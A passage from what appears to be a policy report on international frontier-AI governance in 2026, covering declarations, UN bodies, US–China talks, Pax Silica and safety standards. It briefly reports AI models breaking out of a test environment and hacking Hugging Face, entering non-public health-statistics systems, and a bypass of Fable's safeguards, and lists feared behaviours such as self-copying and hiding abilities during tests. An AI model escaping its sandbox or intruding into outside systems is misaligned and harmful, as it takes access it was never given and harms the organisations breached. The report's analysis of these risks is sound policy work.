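The leaders also ask UN members to "explore creating" an international institution. A government could meet this request by commissioning a study, so it does not commit anyone to creating the institution. The institution would bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed", but the leaders do not define these thresholds. In Seoul more than two years earlier, governments had set out to propose thresholds for severe risk.

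Still, a leader who has signed the call would look inconsistent if they later opposed mandatory testing at home. This political risk may help explain why fewer states have signed it. Only 16 of the 90 countries that endorsed the New Delhi declaration were among the 20 behind the call when it was published. Some of the other 74 may never have been invited, so we can't assume they all refused.

Membership grew quickly because the call is open to leaders of other countries. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries the next day. Britain, France, Japan, India, the United States and China had still not joined. Stanciuc adds that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China and the United States. A government may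 therefore decline to join one text because it is planning a different one.

Eight of the 20 founding countries belong to the EU, whose AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. Much of the call was therefore already law in these countries when they signed it, just as the EU already had its policy in place when it ratified the Council of Europe convention.

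### The Paris declaration of November 2026

On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting at the Élysée Palace that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration separate from the 2025 Paris summit statement. It is especially relevant to frontier AI because companies signed it alongside governments.

Early reports listed six countries and ten companies as endorsing the Paris declaration on AI safety and security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also names four research and policy groups and states that the declaration is open to new endorsements. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, bringing the total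 to nine countries.

The Dutch list has only nine companies because it omits Sakana AI, a Japanese developer. It is unclear whether Sakana withdrew or was left out by mistake when Japan joined. The wording also differs between copies. In the Canadian copy, signatories call for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch copy and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add "verification" to that list. No treaty depositary keeps an authoritative record of such declarations, so anyone who uses one as an indicator should note which copy they used and when it appeared.

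In their firmest promise, developers commit to building mechanisms that can stop a model's operations within their control, "including during training and internal use", a stage that the Council of Europe convention largely exempts. The promise does not set out when a developer must use the mechanism, and it cannot cover downloaded copies of open-weight models.

The promise of outside testing is much weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". For example, if a company currently gives outside testers three days with a new model and the testers ask for thirty, it could refuse and still claim to have kept its promise, because three days is its existing practice.

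Other commitments depend on what governments do later. Signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, so the promise requires nothing in a country whose authorities have set no standard. Signatories see value in sharing timely information about incidents and in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Governments also promise secure channels for whistleblowers.

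In one of the most useful but less prominent clauses, signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. The clause sets no deadline, but anyone will be able to see whether the repository exists and which companies have contributed. A repository with company contributions would be better evidence of progress than several more signatures.

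The declaration drew immediate criticism. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, thinks it is too weak, and points out that it contains no shared limits on risk. The criticism is fair, because without such limits a company could keep every promise in the text and still release a model that most experts thought too dangerous. *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Scott, 2026) adds that nobody yet knows how signatories will enforce the commitments, or how well they can work without the United States and China.

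OpenAI and Anthropic signed the declaration, although the United States did not; its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. The two companies build several of the world's most capable models, so a declaration backed by nine states may affect frontier AI more than one backed by 90. The number of companies that signed is also a poor guide to a declaration's effect, because Synthesia, which mainly makes video avatars, and Black Forest Labs, which mainly makes image generators, each count as much as OpenAI. Google's signature would add far more than either of theirs, but neither Google nor Meta signed, and no Chinese developer is on either list.

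### The United Nations

The UN, where every member state has a vote in the General Assembly, can offer wider participation than any summit. In August 2025 the Assembly adopted a resolution creating the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence without recommending policies, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a regular meeting of governments, companies and other groups. Neither covers military AI or has the power to impose binding rules.

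The Assembly adopted that resolution without a vote, but it approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration in the same month, after its refusal in Paris the year before. Its vote against a panel that can do little more than write reports suggests that this endorsement did not mark a return to international cooperation.

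The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July, and its first full report is due in 2027. In the United Nations press release, panel co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. A shared body of evidence could influence states even though it has no legal force. In the race model of Roussel and colleagues, states become willing to pause together once they believe that a catastrophe would be severe enough. If the panel convinced both Washington and Beijing of this, it could change their behaviour without a treaty, though it is less likely to convince a government that voted against the panel's membership.

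The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. CADE Project's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries. These figures show attendance, not endorsement. The co-chairs wrote the summary, and governments did not have to agree to it. Its main themes were unequal access to AI, technical capacity, human rights and the protection of children. Secretary-General António Guterres put safety and red lines among his own four priorities, according to IISD. The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027.

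The Security Council, the UN's most powerful body, can make decisions that bind every member state, but any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto them. It held a meeting on AI on 23 September, two days after the Call for Control. The Paris declaration cites this meeting as groundwork for cooperation but mentions no decision from it.

Two months later, countries still had not agreed on the basics. On 24 November, Guterres told another Security Council debate that countries needed common baselines for frontier AI and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also wanted frontier AI companies to be accountable, as makers of aircraft and medicines are.

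The day before, at a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, outside the main series, Guterres had asked member states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that he wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from each other.

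The Barbados summit also issued a Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Xinhua describes it mainly as an appeal for investment in AI capacity in the Global South, despite the reference to safety in its title. Participants proposed, for example, that groups of countries share pools of chips. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said they had also urged support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

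A year is very little time to conclude a treaty. The High Seas Treaty took more than two years to enter into force after states agreed on the text. A non-binding framework is more realistic because the General Assembly could adopt one by majority vote even if the United States objected, though American companies would not be bound by it. The main opportunities to prepare a framework by late 2027 are the second Global Dialogue, the Geneva summit and Britain's G20 presidency. Of these, only the G20 includes both leading powers and is small enough for detailed bargaining.

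### The campaign for red lines

Some campaigners want governments to ban particular uses and behaviours of AI outright. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, the director of CeSIA, helped organise the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which appeared during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. The call urges governments to agree on red lines and have them operating, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. No such agreement exists, with less than four weeks left before that deadline.

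The call does not specify the red lines. Its organisers give examples, including bans on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons and on releasing uncontrolled AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure, but do not endorse any particular line. According to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*, many signatories had also backed an earlier statement with a more specific list. It covered AI systems that copy themselves without permission, seek power, carry out cyberattacks on their own or hide their abilities during tests.

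Leaving the red lines unspecified made it easier to attract support. Transformer counted more than 200 signatories at the launch, and the campaign now lists over 300 prominent people and 90 organisations. They include senior Chinese scientists and Z.ai, a Chinese developer. Staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, but Transformer reports that the companies' chief executives did not. Like the summits, the campaign faces the difficulty that people who agree there should be red lines may disagree about where to draw them.

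The organisers argue that red lines are feasible because they are the least that rival states can agree on. The argument has some merit, since even a highly competitive government gains nothing from an AI system that escapes its control. But agreement on a principle may do little to change how states behave. The organisers cite one line that states have already accepted, a ban on mass surveillance and social scoring adopted by all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency. The ban comes from a non-binding 2021 recommendation, and some of the states that adopted it still use AI for surveillance on a very large scale.

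Transformer predicted at the launch that the call would do little to change policy, mainly because of American opposition. That prediction has held up for binding rules. The call may have had more influence on the agenda. Guterres named red lines as a priority in July, and the September leaders wrote about capability thresholds, though both had other reasons to do so, including recent incidents with AI systems.

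### Obligation, precision and delegation

*The Concept of Legalization* (2000), by Kenneth Abbott, Robert Keohane and colleagues, proposes comparing international agreements by their obligation (how firmly they bind members), precision (how clearly they define what members must do) and delegation (how much authority they give outside bodies to interpret and apply the rules). Each is a matter of degree, and an agreement can be strong on one while weak on the others, so the paper does not sort agreements simply into law and non-law.

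A simple version of this method scores each AI text from 0 to 2:

- **Obligation:** 0 if endorsers only express views or make requests of others, 1 if they make promises without legal force, 2 if the text is a treaty.
- **Precision:** 0 if the text contains no concrete step on frontier safety, 1 if it names a step but leaves the main terms open, 2 if an outsider could tell when someone had broken it.
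- **Delegation:** 0 if no outside body has a role, 1 if the text proposes such a body or gives one limited functions, 2 if a body can make binding decisions.

| Text | Countries | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris declaration (2026) | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Call for Control (2026) | 20 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Seoul statement (2024) | 27 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 28 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
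| Council of Europe convention (2024) | 47 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Paris summit statement (2025) | About 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New Delhi declaration (2026) | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| General Assembly resolution (2025) | 193, without a vote | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The clearest pattern is in precision. Every text that names a concrete step on frontier safety has fewer than 30 countries behind it, and none of the four texts with more than 40 countries behind them names such a step. The Bletchley Declaration is a borderline case because it encourages developers to test their models, but scoring it 1 for precision would not change the pattern. Obligation shows no such trend, since the only treaty in the table covers 47 countries. Adding the three scores would be misleading because the convention would tie with the Paris declaration for the highest total, although it requires nothing specific of frontier developers.

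The eight texts have different purposes, and someone else might score a few differently. Timing could also explain part of the pattern. The summits grew just as their hosts turned towards development and the Trump administration replaced Biden's, and either change could have weakened the texts regardless of membership. Timing probably doesn't explain all of it, because the autumn texts came later than the New Delhi declaration and are both narrower and more precise.

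The pattern also does not show the direction of causation. Hosts who want 90 endorsements may remove anything that could put a government off, or a text that was always going to be vague may attract 90 governments because signing it commits them to nothing. Either way, a very long list of endorsers is a reason to suspect that the text requires little.

The United States and China have both accepted three of these texts: the Bletchley Declaration, the New Delhi declaration and the General Assembly resolution. All three score 0 for precision. China has endorsed none of the texts that score higher, and the United States has endorsed only the Seoul statement, under an administration that has since left office.

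A text can be both widely endorsed and precise, as the Montreal Protocol is, but countries that stayed out of the Protocol faced trade restrictions. Governments lose nothing comparable by refusing to sign any of the AI declarations.

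## United States–China talks and rival groups of states

The United States and China have no treaty with each other on frontier AI. Their leaders met three times between May and November 2026 and agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for warning each other about incidents. The two governments' published accounts of these talks are brief, differ from each other, and mention no limit on what either country may build. Each government is also gathering its own partners. Some researchers want mid-sized countries to build frontier models together.

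### From Geneva to Shenzhen

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | "Candid and constructive" talks; concern about misuse of AI, including by China | "In-depth, professional, and constructive" talks; objection to American restrictions |
| Beijing, May 2026 | No formal announcement at first; informal talk of a "protocol" on best practices | An agreement to hold a dialogue between the two governments |
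| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents" | An AI dialogue and a channel for AI-related incidents |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Opposition to global regulation; humans involved in military decisions | Coordination on safety; AI under human control |

The Geneva meeting was the two governments' first formal meeting on AI. It produced no joint statement, project or set of rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The White House and the State Department led the American side, while the Foreign Ministry's North America department led the Chinese side, with support from technology agencies. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame this mismatch for pulling the conversation towards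 politics and trade.

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a clearer statement in Lima that November, affirming the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) also lists AI risks among the subjects on which the leaders reviewed progress. The nuclear statement probably required no concession from either government, although it concerns the gravest decision they could face. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that each side already wanted this restraint for its own reasons, and that they negotiated only when and how to announce it.

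The talks lapsed when Donald Trump returned to office. Interest revived in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that the company would not release the model to the public. Trump visited Beijing a month later. China's Foreign Ministry then announced that the leaders had agreed on a dialogue, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Geopolitechs noted that the White House had not yet formally announced one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails, but that they were hard to agree on with a competitor.

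Xi's state visit to Washington in September produced the most concrete result so far, an agreement to set up an AI dialogue and an incident channel. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes a White House fact sheet announcing both steps, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also reported them. The White House added that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, but the Chinese report uses "artificial intelligence" throughout. The difference is probably stylistic, but it would matter if officials in a crisis had to decide whether an ordinary model counted as "super intelligence".

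The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to work together on AI's security risks.

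News reports of one agreement from Shenzhen rely on remarks by a single official, Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that both presidents wanted humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this would work.

Bessent also described the military agreement in two ways, both quoted in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Reuters, 2026). He first said that humans should take part in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that no "major military operation" should begin without a person. A drone that chose its own target in an existing war would violate the first version but not the second. Bessent's remarks do not show which version the presidents accepted, or whether Xi would describe the agreement the same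 way.

### An incident channel with few details

The September announcements omitted most of the details needed for a usable incident channel. Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, but the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

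By mid-November, no public document named the people who would staff the channel or explained what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent wanted the warnings to be swift, but the governments have announced no response time. The same report cites Christopher LaRoche, who compares the channel with Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow and warns that without shared criteria for giving notice, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

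In June 2026, during an internal exercise at OpenAI, one of the company's models entered non-public parts of an Australian service for health statistics. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If the target in either accident had been a Chinese ministry, its security staff would have seen an intrusion from a leading American laboratory. Nothing published so far establishes whether Washington would have had to warn Beijing.

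A government can also share only what its companies notice and report. According to *Access is Not Safety*, an essay by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey for Uppsala University, Anthropic re-examined its past tests after the Hugging Face incident and found three cases in which its models had got into outside organisations' systems. Even a channel that officials answered within minutes would not have helped with those intrusions until Anthropic knew about them. Requiring companies to tell their own government quickly may therefore matter as much as the channel between the two governments.

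If a working channel existed, a government would also draw conclusions from not receiving a warning. Suppose it detects an intrusion and thinks accident and attack are equally likely. It expects the other side to send a warning after 80% of accidents, and to send a false one as cover for 30% of attacks. A warning would then raise the chance that the intrusion was an accident from 50% to 73%, while no warning would lower it to 22%. Failing to use the channel after an accident could therefore make a crisis worse, so the two sides have good reason to agree on which events require a warning before they rely on it.

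It is unclear whether the exchange that both governments promised for November took place. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, they had announced no separate date for it. Bessent had said that the summit itself would advance the dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), so the governments may count the presidents' conversation there as the exchange. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he said the two sides would share methods for testing models. The presidents' conversation would be a poor substitute for that, since they are unlikely to share such methods themselves.

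### What each government wants

The United States mainly wants to keep its lead. The most advanced AI chip that Chinese buyers can get under licence is Nvidia's H200, which Bessent described as second-tier. Washington tightened its restrictions again just before the Shenzhen meeting, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who expect the new curbs to test the improvement in relations. If Washington thought racing was its biggest problem, it might have offered to relax some controls in return for limits on both sides, but there is no public sign of such an offer.

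American officials also want to keep any cooperation narrow. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) describes a planned dialogue on model testing and serious incidents but mentions no commitment to slow development. Bessent told CNBC that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using.

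This position is coherent if disaster is unlikely, or if a longer lead makes it less likely by leaving more time for testing. But chip controls improve safety in this way only if American companies spend the extra time on caution, which the administration has not required. In the race model of Roussel and colleagues, the leader becomes willing to match a pause at a much lower level of harm from catastrophe than the laggard does. Taken literally, the model implies that Washington either considers that harm very small or values winning more than the model assumes.

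China wants access to technology and time to develop its own. In Geneva in 2024, its officials complained about chip controls. In Beijing two years later, Xi emphasized stability, which CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) interprets as a way to forestall new tariffs and export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander report that a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access to Mythos and that the company's chief executive refused.

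However, Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, which Bessent attributes to their effort to build a domestic supply. He has an interest in presenting the controls as harmless to American sales, but if he is right, permission to buy H200s would now give Washington little leverage. Washington would have to offer something better, such as newer chips, which would reduce its lead more.

MacCarthy and Schonander write that nearly all Chinese models are open-weight, which helps China embed them in other countries' technology. A rule against releasing powerful models openly might reduce misuse, but Beijing would probably see it as an attack on its main commercial strategy. The Trump administration's AI plan also promotes open models, so neither government is likely to propose such a rule.

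China presents itself as the defender of countries that feel excluded from AI. It wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance and rules based on broad consensus, and it leads the World AI Cooperation Organization, which offers technology and training to developing countries. These policies may be sincere, but they also suit China, because the United States leads most of the smaller groups of states and a rule that needs the consent of nearly every state is unlikely to constrain Chinese developers soon.

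Neither government has offered to slow its own AI development. Xi speaks more favorably about AI safety than Trump does, but this is no better evidence of restraint until China accepts a specific limit it would rather avoid.

### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to chips and data centres. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) describes the initiative's aim as a coalition of trusted partners that can compete with China. Jacob Helberg, the official in charge, said in remarks published by the Hudson Institute that American security is "inseparable from our technological edge".

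Ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) lists all ten, as does a State Department photograph caption in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026).

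Larger figures for Pax Silica count its members or the signatories of other texts. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries, the European Union and Taiwan as members, and reports that 35 economies signed a separate statement on AI at the initiative's June summit. The Atlantic Council counts eleven signatories at the launch. The number of signatories on the initiative's texts therefore went from eleven to 35 and then to ten within a year, although its membership more than doubled.

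The San Francisco Declaration creates five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and technology security. According to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), it also gives the signatories common definitions of the technologies and infrastructure they want to protect, but imposes no trade bans or treaty obligations. No working group is assigned to test frontier models or limit their training. The declaration concerns who can obtain the inputs to AI, so its ten signatures are almost no evidence of how carefully anyone will use those inputs.

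The initiative's funding is also unclear. In March, the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. A separate project called Silicon Highway would use cryptography and AI to check cargo, starting in Panama. The department described a commitment of up to $50 million, but the public listing showed total funding of zero.

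Silicon Highway could still be useful for AI safety. A reliable record of where chips go would help catch smugglers, and a future treaty limiting large training runs would need one too. The five working groups could also agree on conditions for selling chips. But the signatories could not control the chip supply on their own, because the Netherlands, which hosts ASML, and Taiwan, which hosts TSMC, did not sign the declaration.

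The declaration does not name China, but Chinese state media took it as directed at their country. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) calls the group an "exclusive small circle" and argues that excluding China will raise costs and slow innovation. The newspaper is an official one defending Chinese interests, but its complaint about cost is plausible. Supporters of Pax Silica could reply that they are willing to pay more to depend less on a rival.

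### Europe and the middle powers

US partners can lose access to American frontier AI models, as happened in June 2026. Early that month, Anthropic gave the EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO access to Mythos 5 so that they could look for flaws in their own software. Ten days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and from Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

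The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* explains that the order followed the discovery of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic later found that every model it tested could produce the same result. The company restored Fable on 1 July, but accounts differ on who regained access to Mythos. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey write that Europe did, whereas MacCarthy and Schonander wrote in mid-July that only approved American users had access.

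The episode strengthened two opposing arguments in Europe. The first is that Europe should rely less on American technology, and the European Commission has proposed a package on technological sovereignty. The second is that Europe should form a closer partnership with the United States under clearer rules. The German Marshall Fund recommends a transatlantic working group to settle disputes over access before they escalate, followed by a wider coalition of allies. It argues that existing export-control groups are too large and slow, because they need consensus to update their lists.

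*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that mid-sized countries pool chips, data and researchers to build frontier models themselves. It argues that a foreign government can cut off countries that adopt American or Chinese systems, while countries that don't adopt them may fall behind economically and militarily. It cites the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents for such a partnership. By its count, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China.

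Chips would be the hardest resource to pool for a partnership without the United States or China. The United States has 75% of the world's AI compute and China has 15%, which leaves at most 10% for such a partnership. Abecassis and colleagues put the EU's share of the world total at 5%. However, the American share is divided among competing companies. If five of them split it evenly, each would have 15% of the world total, so a pool of 10% would be two-thirds the size of one company's. But no partnership would get all of that 10%, much of which is already used for other purposes.

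Distributed training could help because it lets data centres in several countries train one model together. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey consider this promising but acknowledge that nobody has demonstrated the most useful new techniques at the scale of the largest models. Europe would still have to buy its chips, mostly from an American designer, so the US government would keep much of the control the partnership was supposed to escape.

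Another frontier developer could make the race more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when teams know nothing about each other's capabilities, going from two fully hostile teams to three raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. The risk returns to 50% only if enmity among all three falls by a third. A partnership of democracies might be less hostile than a company fighting for market share, and it could choose to test more. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey hope for this, but they concede that a multinational partnership would not favour safety by default. Because its members would be spending public money to catch up, delay would be politically difficult.

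A partnership could still give middle powers something to bargain with. The United States and China have little reason to consult countries that can only buy their AI. A group that has its own model, or controls equipment both powers need, could make its cooperation conditional on safety tests. Countries that supply chipmaking machines may already have more of this influence than a new laboratory would give them for years.

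### Exchange, limits or distrust

American specialists disagree about what talks with China should aim to achieve. MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts to meet regularly about a short list of dangers: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and failures that could damage critical infrastructure. Each side would share how it tests for and reduces these dangers, without making its own precautions depend on the other's. The two sides would not negotiate a treaty or even shared norms.

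An advantage of this plan is that it requires very little trust. If a Chinese laboratory learns a better way to stop its model from helping terrorists, Americans are safer even if China gives nothing in return. The exchange would need limits, because a test for dangerous knowledge can reveal which questions to ask, but the two governments could start with less sensitive material. Kyle Chan of Brookings, cited by EconoTimes, suggests something similar and warns that distrust could hinder even that.

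The plan's weakness is that exchanges improve only the precautions each side already wants to take. Better tests can show a company that its new model is dangerous, but the company still has a reason to release it if it expects a rival to release a similar one next month. The nuclear statement, which MacCarthy and Schonander offer as an example to follow, worked because neither side wanted to let a machine launch its missiles, whereas both sides want to be first with better AI.

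Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the talks to aim for agreements that constrain Chinese development and place "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Such limits could address the release problem, because the company would know that its rival also had to wait. Unlike an exchange, they would also require a way to detect cheating. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, favours a crisis mechanism with red lines for dangers such as AI-enabled cyberattacks, biosecurity threats and model theft. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander thought both ideas went too far for the next phase. The results since then support their forecast, as the governments have agreed to open a channel but have published no red lines.

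McGuire also wants tighter export controls, and he agrees with MacCarthy and Schonander that the AI talks should not cover them. Excluding them would keep a dispute over chips from blocking useful work on safety, but it would also remove the concession that China has sought most consistently. In Stafford and Trager's bargaining model, a lagging state accepts limits because the leader shares other technology with it. MacCarthy and Schonander explicitly reject such a trade. Without that trade, China would have one less reason to accept limits, though it might still do so out of fear of a disaster.

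The United States and China already mix AI talks with trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two countries' teams discussed AI during consultations on economic and trade issues before the September summit. Bessent, who publicly leads the American side of the AI dialogue, also speaks for the administration on chips and tariffs. This overlap means the two sides could exchange concessions across these issues, but it also puts the safety talks at risk whenever the trade talks go badly.

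People who think rivals cannot be trusted consider a lead in technology and the threat of retaliation safer than an agreement. They argue that China could sign a limit, let a favoured laboratory ignore it and use the time to catch up, and that Chinese officials could suspect the United States of the same plan. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a great power can violate a treaty it helped to create.

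The fear of cheating is reasonable, but it is an argument only against unverified limits. A state trying to stay ahead also needs to know about its rival's hidden projects, and its lead does not prevent accidents in its own laboratories, such as the accidents of June and July 2026. Even a state that completely distrusts its rival has reason to want that rival's models tested properly. Rival states can therefore take part in technical exchange without trusting each other, but going further depends mainly on verification.

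Exchange may also build trust too slowly. Two years passed between the Geneva meeting and the agreement in Beijing to talk again. At the current pace of AI progress, the technology may be very different if officials wait that long for trust before discussing limits.

### Whether separate clubs help a common agreement

Small groups can agree on more than large ones, and earlier treaties seemed to have larger effects when a few countries negotiated them. A country can also join more than one group. Japan and the United Kingdom were listed among the countries behind the Paris declaration on AI safety days before they signed the San Francisco Declaration. A small group could agree on common tests among its members and later offer them to all countries.

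At a G7 summit in June, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI asked for a coalition that would go much further than Pax Silica. The German Marshall Fund describes the proposal as an American-led coalition that would set binding safety rules and keep chips from adversaries. It could cover most of the world's frontier compute without China. If Chinese models remained several months behind, members could agree to use part of that lead for testing and still stay ahead. If they agreed to halt indefinitely, China would eventually overtake them.

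A club is more likely to hinder a common agreement when a rival can do nothing to gain admission or have the club's restrictions lifted. Suppose that chip controls cause an excluded country a loss of 2 units a year, and that proper safety tests would cause a loss of 1. If the club lifts the controls once the country accepts the tests, the country gains 1 unit overall by accepting. If the controls stay regardless, accepting the tests only adds to its losses. The Montreal Protocol's trade measures worked in the first way, while American chip controls on China currently work in the second, because they are meant to preserve an American lead and safer Chinese models would not help do that.

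The benefits of membership also have to be dependable. The June order cut off allies along with everyone else, so a country might reasonably hesitate to accept burdensome safety rules in return for American technology that Washington could withdraw within days. A club that offered access in exchange for following safety rules would need to promise that members in good standing keep their access, and to state what an outsider, including China, would have to do to get it.

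## Shared safety standards: what the texts require and who has adopted them

A club that rewards its members for following safety rules first needs written rules. The G7, the European Union, the United States, China and the international standards bodies have all published texts that could serve as a starting point, and most of the leading Western developers have accepted at least one of them. The texts cover largely the same good practices, such as assessing risks before release and guarding models against theft, but none sets a level of danger at which every developer must stop.

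### How a standard is made and gains force

Many international AI standards come from a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards bodies, one per country. A member proposes a topic, experts draft a text, and the national bodies comment and vote. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. The process usually takes about three years.

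Following a finished standard is voluntary unless a buyer or a law requires it. Some companies adopt one because customers trust the certificate. If a health ministry buys chatbots only from certified suppliers, any company that wants the contract has to meet the standard. A law can also require a standard by name, or reward companies for using it. The usual reward in the EU is a "presumption of conformity", under which a company that follows the standard is treated as obeying the matching part of the law unless a regulator shows otherwise.

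The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, for AI standards in May 2023. By October 2025 the work was so late that they decided to skip the final vote on drafts that did well in consultation and leave any comments for the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an "exceptional and temporary measure". The first European standard for the EU's AI Act, on quality management, came out in July 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It became applicable on 14 October, about 41 months after the Commission's request, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

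The new standard has little to do with frontier models. The European Commission's request linked the presumption of conformity to "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants. Two companion standards serve the same purpose but are at an earlier stage. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) was still a draft in May, and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, on cybersecurity, is planned for publication in January 2027. For the most capable models, the Act relies on a code of practice until a suitable standard exists.

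### What each text asks of a frontier developer

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists eleven voluntary actions. It is part of a package that G7 ministers endorsed in December 2023. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa) describes the package as a promising sign of international alignment. The dangers named in the code include cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and help with biological and nuclear weapons. Under the code, developers should test models at several points before release, partly through independent outsiders, and store model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) securely with limited access.

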